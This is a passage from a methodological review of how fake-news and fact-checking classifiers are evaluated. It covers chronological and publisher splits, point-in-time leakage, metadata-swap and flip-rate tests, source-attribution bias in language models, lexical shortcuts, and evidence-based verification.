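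Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026) report results for unfamiliar users separately in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*. They sorted the posts in Fakeddit and GossipCop by date, trained on the first 70%, tuned on the next 10% and tested on the last 20%. The training set did not include 27% of the 1.59 million Fakeddit users or 19% of the GossipCop users. Features describing users' past interactions raised accuracy by 6–8% over the text of the post. They computed these features from the training data alone, so they had none for users missing from the training set. When they gave those users approximate features borrowed from existing users, macro-F1 for the group rose by around 9–10%.

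### Splitting by date

A chronological split trains a model on older items and tests it on newer ones, because a deployed system has to classify items newer than its training data. It also keeps some events seen in training out of the test set, since people stop posting about most stories after a while. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) compared chronological and random splits on four rumour benchmarks and found that random splits could significantly overestimate performance for every dataset and model tested.

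The effect of splitting by date varies between studies. Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, measured a drop of 7–8% in macro-F1 on Fakeddit when the test posts came from periods missing from the training data, but the drop did not grow steadily with time. Zhou and colleagues trained on 2018 articles, tested on each month of 2019, and found no clear link between accuracy and the length of the gap. They suggest that their models had not memorised events, or that reliable and unreliable sites cover the same events, which would make an event a poor guide to the label. The models may also have recognised sites by their style, which would still work a year later if the same sites were publishing. Researchers therefore still need to split by publisher, even when a model does well on later dates.

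A single cut-off date tests only one transition from older to newer data. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) repeats the test in two ways, using false claims by Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. It first trains on a six-month window that moves forward in time, then on a window that starts at six months and grows, keeping all the older data. If the fixed window does better, old examples may be reducing the model's accuracy, whereas if the growing window does better, the extra data helps more than its age hurts.

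When a model uses engagement, the engagement data must be split by date as well as the posts, because people keep sharing old posts. In *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied models that link two articles if the same users reposted both. Such models usually build one network from the whole dataset, so a repost made during the test period can create a link between two training articles. Kim and colleagues instead cut the articles, reposts and list of active users at the same date, and built separate networks for training, validation and testing. With this split, the F1 of existing methods fell by up to 8.6 points on the two halves of FakeNewsNet.

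Even this split gives the model some information from the future, because the model classifies an article from the first day of the test period using reposts from the whole period. The score therefore measures how well the model performs once that period is over, which may be long after a platform would have needed the classification.

### Six axes in one benchmark

Misinfo-general, the benchmark that Verhoeven and colleagues built from the relabelled NELA collections, splits training and test data by time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation. A developer could, for example, train on left-leaning outlets and test on right-leaning ones, or leave conspiracy sites out of training and see whether the model still flags them.

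Verhoeven and colleagues tested a common class of baseline models on all six axes. They conclude that misinformation detectors currently cannot generalise beyond the kind of data they were trained on. They also used the articles' metadata to find failures that the overall classification scores did not necessarily reveal. For example, a model with a good average score could do well on large outlets and poorly on small ones.

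The axes overlap, so a drop in performance on one may partly reflect another. An outlet's rating determines its label, and leaning and type are largely properties of the outlet too. Holding out all conspiracy sites therefore also tests the model on unseen publishers. To isolate the effect of misinformation type, the developer should compare the result with a split that holds out the same number of publishers of mixed types. Similarly, a test on a later year also contains new events and topics.

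### Using only what existed at the time

A split controls which posts the model learns from but not what it receives about each one, so a dataset can violate the point-in-time rule under any split. To apply the rule, the developer sets a prediction time, such as one minute or one hour after posting, and then checks that the value in every field was available by then.

| Field | Common fault in data collected later | Value to use |
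|---|---|---|
| Shares and comments | Final totals | Only those made before the prediction time |
| Followers | Total on the day of collection | A saved count from before the prediction time, or nothing |
| Account age | Measured up to the day of collection | Time from the account's creation to the post |
| Earlier false ratings | Includes ratings published later | Only ratings already published |
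| Publisher's rating | Today's rating | The rating in force at the time |

Share counts are the easiest to fix if the dataset records the time of each share. A classifier judging HarbourWatch's post one hour after it appeared, for example, would receive only the shares made by 22:14. Wu and Hooi ran a similar test by cutting off the comments early. With only the first 10% of comments, their method scored 57.5% on Twitter15 and 60.7% on Twitter16, about four points lower than with all the comments.

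Follower totals are harder to correct, because the count at the time of posting cannot be recovered from one taken months later. The account may have gained followers from the post itself. The platform may also have suspended the account for spreading falsehoods, leaving a gap in the data from which a model can infer the label. Account age can be a less obvious problem. If the compilers measure it up to the day of collection, it includes the time since the post appeared, so a model can use it to estimate roughly when that was.

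*ThreatLens* (2026), a system for ranking software vulnerabilities, had the same problem with database records that change after publication. Its developers could not rebuild the old versions, so they removed the fields most likely to have changed and tested the effect of removing others that might contain later information. Researchers testing a misinformation classifier can likewise leave out the follower count if nobody saved it when the post was published, or at least report the score without it.

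Siddique and colleagues show how to rebuild features when the dates are available. They ordered users by their first interaction, so that the test set contained people who joined the discussion later. They then recalculated the features for each time slot from the tweets posted up to then. A calculation can still read a later row by mistake, which would make the test invalid. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, therefore checks its features with automatically generated tests, which found errors that human review had missed. For a post classifier, such a test could add random shares dated after the prediction time and check that none of the features change.

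### A model audit from another field

*Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) offers a procedure for finding these errors in a finished benchmark. The audit covers four datasets in which a model predicts how an individual's future activity will be distributed, for example which music genres a user will listen to. It assigns each label a query time, when the model must predict it, and an availability time, when all the activity it summarises has happened. The model may receive only activity from before the query time, and earlier labels only if they were available by then.

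Their audit has three steps:

1. Establish when each label became available, using the data as well as the documentation. The documentation said that each label in three of the datasets covered the following week. Comparing the labels with activity on the surrounding days showed that each covered a single day, about five days later.
2. Replay the evaluation and record everything the model receives too early. On those three datasets, the program handed over each label one day after its query time, although the label could not be known for six or seven days.
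3. Rerun the evaluation with the same data, test items and metric, but withhold each input until it would have existed. Wang and colleagues did this in training and validation as well as testing, because a model trained with early labels learns to rely on them.

Methods that used past labels lost 3–17% of their score on the three datasets, and the rankings changed. In the fourth dataset, on trade between countries, a program that only added up each country's trade scored a perfect 1.000, because the evaluation gave it the year's figures before it had to predict them. With the correct cut-off, it scored 0.855.

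The distinction between the two times also applies to an account's record. If HarbourWatch posted a false claim on 1 March and fact-checkers rated it on 9 March, the rating may count when the model judges a post from 10 March but not one from 5 March. This delay also affects a chronological split. If fact-checks take two weeks, a model trained on 31 March could not have had labels for posts from the second half of the month, so the developer should leave those posts out of training. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) identifies articles published after a claim as another source of leakage, so any evidence that a system looks up needs a date limit too.

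### Shortcuts that survive a split, and topics that are simply harder

A group-disjoint split cannot detect a shortcut that works in every group. GossipCop is an extreme case because all its "real" articles come from E! Online, so a model can still recognise the site or its readers after a chronological split. Kim and colleagues' own method reached an F1 of 93.0% on GossipCop under their stricter date rules, but it could have done so by using this shortcut. A publisher split cannot settle the question either, because holding out E! Online leaves no "real" articles in the training set.

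The features that Karnam and colleagues used on Fakeddit raise a similar doubt. Fakeddit's labels depend on the Reddit community, and many users presumably return to the same communities. A record of who interacts with whom could therefore reveal the community, and so the label, in 2019 as well as in 2018. Holding out whole communities would test this, but the result would be rough because there are only 22.

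Changing how the data is split does not correct wrong labels. Wu and Hooi found a tweet in Twitter15 that was labelled "false" because its keywords matched a fact-check of a fabricated image, although the tweet links to an authentic Reuters photograph related to Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A model that judged this tweet correctly would be marked wrong under any split.

A score can also fall because the held-out posts or articles are harder to classify. In Zhou and colleagues' test set, sports words were common in the titles that RoBERTa classified correctly, and political words were common in those it got wrong. A held-out group with more political articles would therefore lower the score even if the model had never relied on recognising sites. Later rumours may likewise be harder than earlier ones. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*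 addresses this by also reversing the chronological split, training on the newest rumours and testing on the oldest. If accuracy falls in both directions, the difficulty of recent rumours cannot be the whole explanation.

A more direct check trains two models on equal numbers of posts and tests them on the same posts, so the difficulty of the topic affects both. The first model's training posts all come from events outside the test set, while the second's include some from the test events. If both score 60%, the topic is probably hard. If the first scores 60% and the second 90%, familiarity with the test events added 30 points, though some of that gain may come from facts about the events in the second model's training posts.

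## Changing the metadata while the post stays the same

Splitting the data compares a model's results on different posts, so differences between the posts can distort the comparison. Changing only the metadata avoids this because the post stays the same. HarbourWatch's sentence about the water plant would be just as true or false if the city's main newspaper had published it. If the model's verdict changes when only the account does, the model is using the account to reach that verdict.

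A developer can test what a trained model does with metadata in four ways. From least to most direct, they are dropping the metadata and retraining, shuffling the metadata across posts, scoring an even mix of true and false posts from reputable and disreputable accounts, and swapping the account or the counts while keeping the post the same.

### Dropping the metadata and retraining

To measure ablation loss, a developer trains the model twice on the same posts, once with the metadata and once without, and subtracts the second score from the first. The result shows whether a classifier needs metadata to reach its score, but not reliably whether the original model relied on it, because the retrained model can learn to use information in the text instead.

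In an extreme case, every disreputable account in a dataset signs its posts with a slogan. Half the posts come from these accounts, and 90% of them are false, while 90% of the other posts are true. A model that uses only the account field is 90% accurate. A model retrained without that field learns to use the slogans instead and is also 90% accurate. The ablation therefore shows no loss of accuracy, even though the original model would reverse its prediction on any post whose account was changed from reputable to disreputable.

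Verma's audit of the newswire corpus shows the same thing on real data. Without the telltale subject headings, a model still reached an F1 of 0.994 from titles and text. After Verma also removed the news agency's name and all duplicate articles, F1 was 0.981. The model could still recognise newswire reports by words such as "said" and the names of weekdays, and the other articles by words such as "featured" and "image". Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights left an F1 of 0.926.

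The loss of accuracy can be small even when nothing substitutes for the account. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, replacing the reputation rule with the content model lowers accuracy by only five points, although the rule classifies posts by account alone.

A large ablation loss is more informative, because it means the metadata gave the model information it could not get from the text. Training results also vary by chance, so the developer should retrain both versions several times before interpreting a difference of a point or two.

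### Shuffling metadata across posts

In a shuffle test, the developer keeps the trained model and gives each test post the metadata of another post chosen at random. The shuffle loss is the original score minus the average score over, say, 20 shuffles. Because the model isn't retrained, it can't learn a substitute for the metadata. In the slogan example, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 50%.

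The developer should move all the fields of one account together, because shuffling each column separately could give an account created yesterday ten years of fact-checked posts.

Shuffling understates how much a model depends on the account, because many posts from reputable accounts get the metadata of another reputable account. Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. If new metadata corrects ten verdicts and makes ten others wrong, the shuffle loss is zero, so the developer should also count the changed verdicts.

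### Scoring an even mix of posts

A balanced test set contains equal numbers of true and false posts from reputable accounts, and the same numbers from disreputable accounts. A model that uses only the account's reputation scores 50% on it. Each post needs its own label, because labeling by source would mark every post from a reputable account as true and every post from a disreputable account as false.

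The main measure is how much more accurate the model is on posts that match their account's reputation than on posts that don't. With 50 posts in each of the four groups, a model might classify 93 of the 100 matching posts and 42 of the 100 mismatched ones correctly, which gives an overall accuracy of 67.5% and a gap of 51 points. The same model would score about 85% on an ordinary test set in which 85% of posts match.

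Posts that break the usual pattern, such as false posts from reputable accounts, are scarce. A developer who has only ten of these can give them extra weight, but each one still changes the accuracy for that group by ten percentage points.

The gap may also arise because a respected newspaper's mistake is harder to recognise than a hoax site's fabrication, even for a model without metadata. Running a content-only model on the same four groups shows how much of the gap remains without the account field.

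### Swapping the account on 200 posts

A swap test scores the same post under different metadata, so the difficulty of the post cannot explain the result. Let f(c, m) be the model's probability that a post with content c and metadata m is false. The developer scores each post with its first set of metadata, m, and then with another set, m′. The two basic measures are

flip rate = posts whose verdict changes / all posts scored

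mean score change = E[f(c, m′) − f(c, m)],

where E stands for the average over posts.

Suppose a developer takes 200 posts about local news and scores each one twice, first with the city newspaper listed as the poster and then with HarbourWatch. The model labels a post "false" when it assigns a probability above 0.5 that the post is false.

| Verdict under the newspaper | "True" under HarbourWatch | "False" under HarbourWatch |
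|---|---|---|
| "True" (120 posts) | 80 | 40 |
| "False" (80 posts) | 6 | 74 |

The verdict changed for 40 + 6 = 46 posts, a flip rate of 23%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200) = 0.23 ± 0.058,

or about 17% to 29%. This assumes that the 200 posts are independent. If they concern only ten events, the developer should resample whole events instead, which will usually give a wider interval. The interval also applies only to these two accounts. A claim about disreputable accounts in general requires many pairs of accounts.

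Most of the flips were from "true" under the newspaper's name to "false" under HarbourWatch's. The model called 40% of the posts false under the newspaper's name and 57% under HarbourWatch's, a difference of 17 points with an interval of about 11 to 23. If 23 posts had flipped in each direction, the flip rate would still be 23%, but this difference would be zero. A conditional flip rate includes only posts that started with one verdict. Of the 120 posts the model called "true" under the newspaper's name, it called 33% "false" under HarbourWatch's.

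The mean score change adds information because flips depend on the threshold. A post that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 flips after a change of 0.10, while one that moves from 0.05 to 0.45 does not flip after a change of 0.40. Rises and falls can cancel in the mean, so the developer should also report the mean absolute change.

A claim's truth does not depend on who posted it, so when swapping the account changes the verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. With a flip rate of 23%, accuracy averaged over the two accounts cannot exceed 88.5%. This calculation needs no labels, so a swap test can be run on posts that nobody has fact-checked.

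### Noise floors and positive controls

Some verdicts change even when the metadata does not, because many language models generate text partly at random. The developer can measure this by submitting every post twice with identical metadata. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) reports that 96–97% of verdicts agreed when three of Anthropic's Claude models were given the same prompts twice. If 3% or 4% of such a model's verdicts flip when the metadata changes, the flips could all be noise.

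Irrelevant details about the poster provide another baseline. AlDahoul and Zaki gave invented posters a star sign, a favourite colour and a pet, none of which bears on whether a claim is true. After training, the models' response to a favourite-colour emoji had shifted as much as their response to the poster's job, the effect under study. AlDahoul and Zaki counted a shift for jobs only if it was clearly larger than the shifts for irrelevant details.

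If the model's output doesn't change, that result needs checking too, because the model may have ignored the account block altogether. AlDahoul and Zaki used a positive control, a change that ought to matter, by giving some posters two earlier posts rated false. They excluded five of the 11 models they tried, each because it did not react to this control, could not tell true claims from false ones, or did not answer in the required format.

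### Combinations that could not occur

Swapping metadata can produce a post that could never exist, such as one with 1,900 shares a second after it appeared. The training data contains nothing like it, so the model's answer is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. The developer should choose replacement accounts that post on the same subject in the same language, and change related fields together, so that a post with more likes also has more shares and comments. AlDahoul and Zaki drew each poster's job and education as a pair to keep the profiles plausible, and added a party label only to politically neutral claims.

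Combinations that are merely rare, such as a crank's correct warning, should stay in the test, because a classifier will meet them in use.

### Account identity that stays in the text

After the developer replaces the account field, the text may still identify the original account through its name, a link to its site or its standard sign-off. If HarbourWatch's post ended with "Follow HarbourWatch for updates", the swapped version would name two different sources. House style, a publisher's habits of wording and layout, is harder to find and remove. A model could recognise a publisher by its style, ignore the account field and get a flip rate of zero. A low flip rate therefore shows only that the fields the developer changed have little effect on the model's output.

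To find out how much identity remains, the developer can try to predict the publisher from the text:

1. Prepare the text exactly as the misinformation classifier receives it, without the metadata fields.
2. Take 20 publishers with 200 posts each, so that guessing would be right 5% of the time.
3. Put some of each publisher's posts in the training set and the rest in the test set, keeping near-copies and posts about the same event on one side.
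4. Train a model to name the publisher.
5. Delete names, account handles, links, datelines and standard closing lines, then repeat.

If accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, the deleted items helped identify the source, but the remaining text still reveals a great deal about it. Topic may be part of the reason, because a site that covers only football is easy to recognise. Repeating the test with posts on one subject reduces the influence of topic and leaves mainly style. In the newswire corpus, the agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so removing it is an obvious first step, though Verma's results show that this achieves little there.

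A high score means that a classifier could identify publishers, which is not proof that it does so when judging truth.

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, faced the same difficulty when predicting the political leaning of 34,737 news articles. They tested on outlets absent from the training data and added adversarial training, which discourages a model from keeping information that a second model could use to identify the outlet. They report large improvements over standard language models on unseen outlets. A developer who tries this should run the publisher test again, because a different model may still detect traces of the outlet that the second one missed.

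### Language models told that a text has a different author

Language models can read an account description as ordinary text, so swap tests on them are easy to run. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. The models first wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The conditions either gave no author or attributed the statement to a person, a person of a given nationality or a language model.

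When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most in DeepSeek Reasoner (6.2 points). On international relations, agreement dropped by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

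One of the largest individual changes also shows the problem with implausible combinations. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement's author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view, so it was reacting partly to the mismatch between author and opinion. The experiment measured agreement with opinions, so it does not show how often a true-or-false verdict would change.

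In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested both ratings and verdicts by giving seven commercial models 800 PolitiFact claims, each attributed to invented posters. Six of the models rated how likely each claim was to be false on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings rose by between 1.3 and 7.0 points when the poster had two earlier posts rated false. For GPT-4o, the seventh model, the researchers read the probability of "false" directly, and it also rose. But when the models had to answer "true" or "false", the poster's record barely changed the verdicts of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

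Changing the poster's job from accountant to line cook, for example, did not make any of the seven models rate claims as more likely false. AlDahoul and Zaki did find such an effect, of less than one percentage point, in two open models trained with one publicly available recipe. In one of them, OLMo-2 32B, about 2% of verdicts differed between jobs (the flip rate) both before and after that training. The differences favoured people with lower-status jobs before training and were balanced afterwards, which the flip rate alone would not show.

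Other models show much higher flip rates. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, took 8,243 statements from LIAR and made male and female versions by changing the speaker's job title, for example to "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman". Across six models, between 6.5% and 23.6% of verdicts differed between the two versions, with the highest figure coming from the smallest model, Llama-3.2 3B. The models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness, so part of the difference is probably noise. Five models leaned significantly in one direction on at least one comparison, some against men and some against women, but even the strongest of these effects was small by the usual standards.

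A fact-checking system may also receive reliability ratings for the sources of its evidence. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped "high" and "low" trust labels on 1,584 claims without changing the evidence texts or source names. They counted only pairs of answers in which the model had stated a confidence of at least 0.7 for one of the two. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters changed 4% to 23% of these verdicts, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Veri-R1, a smaller model trained for fact-checking, changed 16% to 50%. The models gave their most likely answer each time, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

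Many of the flips were to or from "not enough information", which a developer might accept as caution. Su and colleagues therefore count reversals between "supported" and "refuted" separately, and these made up 13–40% of flips on their main dataset. In one case, the claim was that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Raising the rating of one Facebook source changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. The new verdict happened to be correct, so this flip would have improved the model's accuracy.

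Training on fact-checking examples raised the flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter model from 10.5% to 15.0% on the main dataset, while its accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.1%. The training reward did not include trust labels, but every training claim with a low-trust source had the answer "refuted", so the model could learn to associate low trust with that answer from the data.

Su and colleagues then trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the exchanged labels, keeping the correct verdict the same. This cut flips by 7–35% in four of six settings for the 4-billion-parameter model, without reducing accuracy, but had no detectable effect on the larger model. Prompting the models to base the verdict on the evidence did not help either. In one case the flip rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, mostly because of extra "not enough information" answers, which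 the prompt had encouraged when all sources were rated low.

### Outlet names and follower counts

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 language models to choose one of three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlet. The test covered 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the larger models chose, generally in favour of those labelled with left-leaning or centrist outlets. Instructing the models not to favour any source had little effect. Choosing an article is a different task from judging its truth, but a system that selects evidence before giving a verdict does both.

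The form of the name also mattered. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name and 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A swap test should therefore name the account in the same form that the deployed system will use.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts to avoid real reputations. They presented 13 open-weight models with 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts and measured the mean change in an answer's probability when they added sources. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. All tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

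Follower counts are the closest of these cues to likes and verified badges, and the evidence on them is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that some models preferred sources with fewer followers, and that GPT-4.1 Mini's preference depended on whether they asked it about the sources directly or had it choose between articles. A developer whose classifier receives likes or a badge should therefore test those fields rather than rely on results for follower counts.

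Party labels have a similar effect on other judgments. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports that language models rated the same political sentences as more positive or negative depending on which Austrian party's name accompanied them. The models also reacted to the names of the two centrist parties, whereas human coders in an earlier study reacted only to the parties at the extremes.

### How people respond to engagement counts

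Experiments with people give conflicting results. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, used an online game that imitated a social media feed. About 8,600 players saw some 120,000 articles, half of them from low-credibility sources, each with a random number of likes and shares. Players could share, like, fact-check or skip an article. They liked or shared low-credibility articles more often when the number was higher (rank correlation 0.97, against 0.66 for mainstream articles) and fact-checked them less often (−0.97, against −0.62). Avram and colleagues calculated these correlations from averages over groups of articles with similar counts, so they show how steady the trend was but give little information about its size.

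Two later experiments found no clear effect of engagement, though neither repeated the game. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each, with no, low, medium or high engagement. The engagement level did not significantly change how accurate people thought the headlines were or how willing they were to share them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) tested whether showing upvotes and comment counts changed which posts people selected from a feed. The estimated odds of selection rose by 14%, but the interval ran from a fall of 23% to a rise of 63%, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

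The difference may come from the tasks. Avram and colleagues recorded quick choices in a game that awarded points, while Hoq and colleagues asked for considered ratings. If the effect in the game also occurs on real platforms, a post's share count partly reflects the counts that earlier users saw. A poster could then raise the share count by buying the first few thousand likes, and so influence the input to a classifier trained on engagement.

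## Checking whether a content score reflects verification

A developer can remove every metadata field, hold out publishers and events, and still have a classifier that judges claims from their text alone, without checking them. Suppose HarbourWatch's sentence about the water plant is true in March, and another account posts the same words in June, when the plant is running normally. A model that receives only the sentence must give the same verdict both times, so one verdict is wrong. To get both right, it needs information from outside the text, such as the water company's notices for each date.

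A content-only model can score well above chance without comparing claims with evidence. It may have learned wording that goes with one label, or it may have learned in training how a well-known story turned out, which can produce correct verdicts on old claims.

### Wording that predicts the label

One simple check is to compare the classifier with a model that only counts words. Such a model cannot distinguish "the city shut the plant" from "the plant shut the city", or check whether either is true, so any accuracy it reaches comes from vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues trained one on the titles in FakeNewsNet and got about 78% accuracy, while a BERT model that received both title and article got 81%. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" were mainly celebrity names, such as "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Those that counted most towards "reliable" included "season", "awards" and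 "the". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact-checkers' choice of stories, because most of the unreliable articles had clickbait titles about celebrities. On Fakeddit, the word counter did slightly better than BERT.

They advise dataset compilers to run such a model and read its most heavily weighted words. If the model scores close to the best system and its top words have nothing to do with truth, the benchmark probably rewards vocabulary. A large gap between the scores does not show that the benchmark is sound, since a bigger model may use a subtler cue, such as a publisher's style.

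Thibault and colleagues flagged 12 datasets, six of short claims and six of longer texts, in which the 40 most frequent words predicted the label too well. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets mentioning politicians are labeled false. Tweets containing "vaccines" are also consistently labeled false, while those containing "marijuana" are always labeled true. A model trained on this data could learn to label any tweet about vaccines false.

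Wan and colleagues tested how readily detectors learn such cues, using 14 existing benchmarks and two new ones. The seven detectors were two language models prompted without further training, two classifiers built on BERT and the similar model DeBERTa, and three systems designed to resist bias.

Their first test reversed the pairing of cue and label between training and testing. It used four cues already in the data: sentiment, style, topic and how predictable the wording was. With sentiment as the cue, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on PHEME, but only from 96.1% to 90.2% on AntiVax, a set of tweets about vaccines. Individual results like these are uncertain because the test sets seem to have been small (the PHEME figures would match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29).

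For the second test, the language model Llama 3 rewrote the items to add a cue, for example by making some formal and others informal. Human reviewers found that the rewriting usually didn't change whether an item was true. The table gives average accuracy over all 16 benchmarks.

| Cue added by rewriting | DeBERTa (%) | DeBERTa with the best remedy (%) | Llama 3, prompted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
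| None | 80.2 | – | 58.8 |
| General rewriting | 11.2 | 36.2 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 45.4 | 52.6 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Author's apparent age | 74.6 | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Author's apparent gender | 74.0 | 72.8 | 53.6 |

An accuracy of 6% is far worse than guessing, so DeBERTa must have relied almost entirely on the cue. After training on the sentiment version, it also became better at labelling sentiment in two unrelated datasets. The systems designed to resist bias also fell below 25% accuracy on the first four cues. Age and gender had little effect, probably because Llama 3 could not convincingly imitate writers of a particular age or gender.

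The test is deliberately extreme, so it shows how easily a detector learns a strong cue, but not how much of an ordinary benchmark score depends on one. Prompted models could not learn the pairing, which explains why their accuracy barely changed. Their accuracy was also only 54% and 59% to begin with, so its stability is not evidence that they were checking facts.

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite every text before training and testing, either as a paraphrase, as a summary limited to the facts, or in a neutral form. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but lowered accuracy by a point or two where the cue had done little harm. Rewriting removes cues without adding evidence, so a calm paraphrase of HarbourWatch's post is no better verified than the original.

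### Verification step by step

To verify the post, a person or program would go through four steps.

1. Isolate the claim. The sentence makes three claims: the city has shut the northern plant, somebody found lead in the supply, and the lead is the reason for the closure. The checker must also establish which city and which date the post refers to.
2. Retrieve dated evidence. Useful sources include the water company's notices, laboratory results and local reporting, provided that they existed when the verdict was due. Other accounts repeating the post don't count as independent evidence.
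3. Compare. For each claim, the checker decides whether each source supports it, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Give a verdict or abstain. If the company confirms the closure but nobody has published test results, the first claim is supported and the second remains open.

The second step may take several searches. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives Mira's birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. A search for the original sentence may miss the third passage because the two share only one content word, "France".

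Labels need dates because the same claim can deserve different verdicts at different times. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* gives the example of posts saying that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Facebook removed them as false in April 2020 but allowed them again from 27 May 2021, after the idea began to attract serious attention. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents a Japanese benchmark that ties the label on each of its 1,913 claims to a fixed reference time.

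Checking each sentence separately can miss what an article leaves out. Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, describe a report of a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. Other coverage revealed that only two officers had been on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. Their system retrieves news from the preceding days and has a language model write down what each sentence omits. A classifier then uses these notes along with the article. The system's macro-F1 was 2.56 points higher than that of the best earlier omission-detection system on an English benchmark and 2.84 points higher on a Chinese one. The gain suggests the notes are useful but doesn't establish that each one describes a real or important omission.

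A classifier limited to "true" and "false" cannot carry out the last step properly. At 21:15, a minute after HarbourWatch's post, there may be no evidence either way, in which case the right answer is "not enough information".

### Claims that the text cannot settle

Thibault and colleagues measured how often a claim's text gives a checker enough to work with. Eight human experts labelled 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each, and a language model labelled another 300 from each. They used three categories:

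- feasible: the text contains enough context to determine whether it is true
- feasible with web search: some key information is missing, but a search could supply it
- not feasible: the text is too vague even for a search, as in "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't identify the senator

All nine annotators, including the language model, placed at least half of the claims outside the first category. Even with search, less than 75% of the claims in most datasets were feasible, a threshold Thibault and colleagues consider generous. Longer texts did better because they supply more context. The annotators judged how much information the claims contained and did not have to verify them, so the real share of checkable claims could be lower.

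The team also had GPT-4 judge claims from 24 datasets, once from the text alone and once with a web search tool. F1 was higher with search on 14 datasets and lower on 10.

| Dataset | F1 with search (%) | F1 without search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFND | 56.5 | 42.0 |
| Snopes Fact-news | 90.6 | 81.4 |
| LIAR-New | 69.7 | 63.6 |
| FEVER | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| LIAR | 44.8 | 50.7 |
| Rumors | 69.5 | 80.7 |
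| PubHealthTab | 30.8 | 49.3 |
| Average of all 24 | 64.6 | 65.0 |

If at least half of such claims need a search, search should have helped far more. GPT-4's training data may have already contained many of the answers, since much of the test data predates the end of its training. The model may also have guessed the missing context correctly, or found misleading pages when it searched. For Snopes claims, the search could have returned the fact-check that supplied the label, which would raise the score without any independent checking. So a model can score well without search even on claims that can't be verified from their text alone, and a higher score with search doesn't prove that it weighed evidence.

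Scoring against the labels also marked some valid answers as wrong. Two annotators read GPT-4's explanations for 100 LIAR-New verdicts that disagreed with the label, and agreed that 55 were valid and 30 were not. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the dataset's text did not mention the video, and the statement was true on its own. For 100 verdicts that matched the label, the annotators agreed that 76 explanations were valid and one was invalid.

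Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 random correct answers and 25 incorrect ones, along with their inputs. For a content model, the developer can check whether anything in the input could have justified each correct answer.

### Facts the model already knows

It is harder to test whether a large language model is checking a story or only reading it, because the model's training data may include the story's outcome. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* tests for this on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers examined, with the web evidence annotators found for each. The researchers asked the model Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims without evidence, then replaced the names in each claim with placeholders and asked again.

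| | Names shown | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Recall on supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Recall on refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 |

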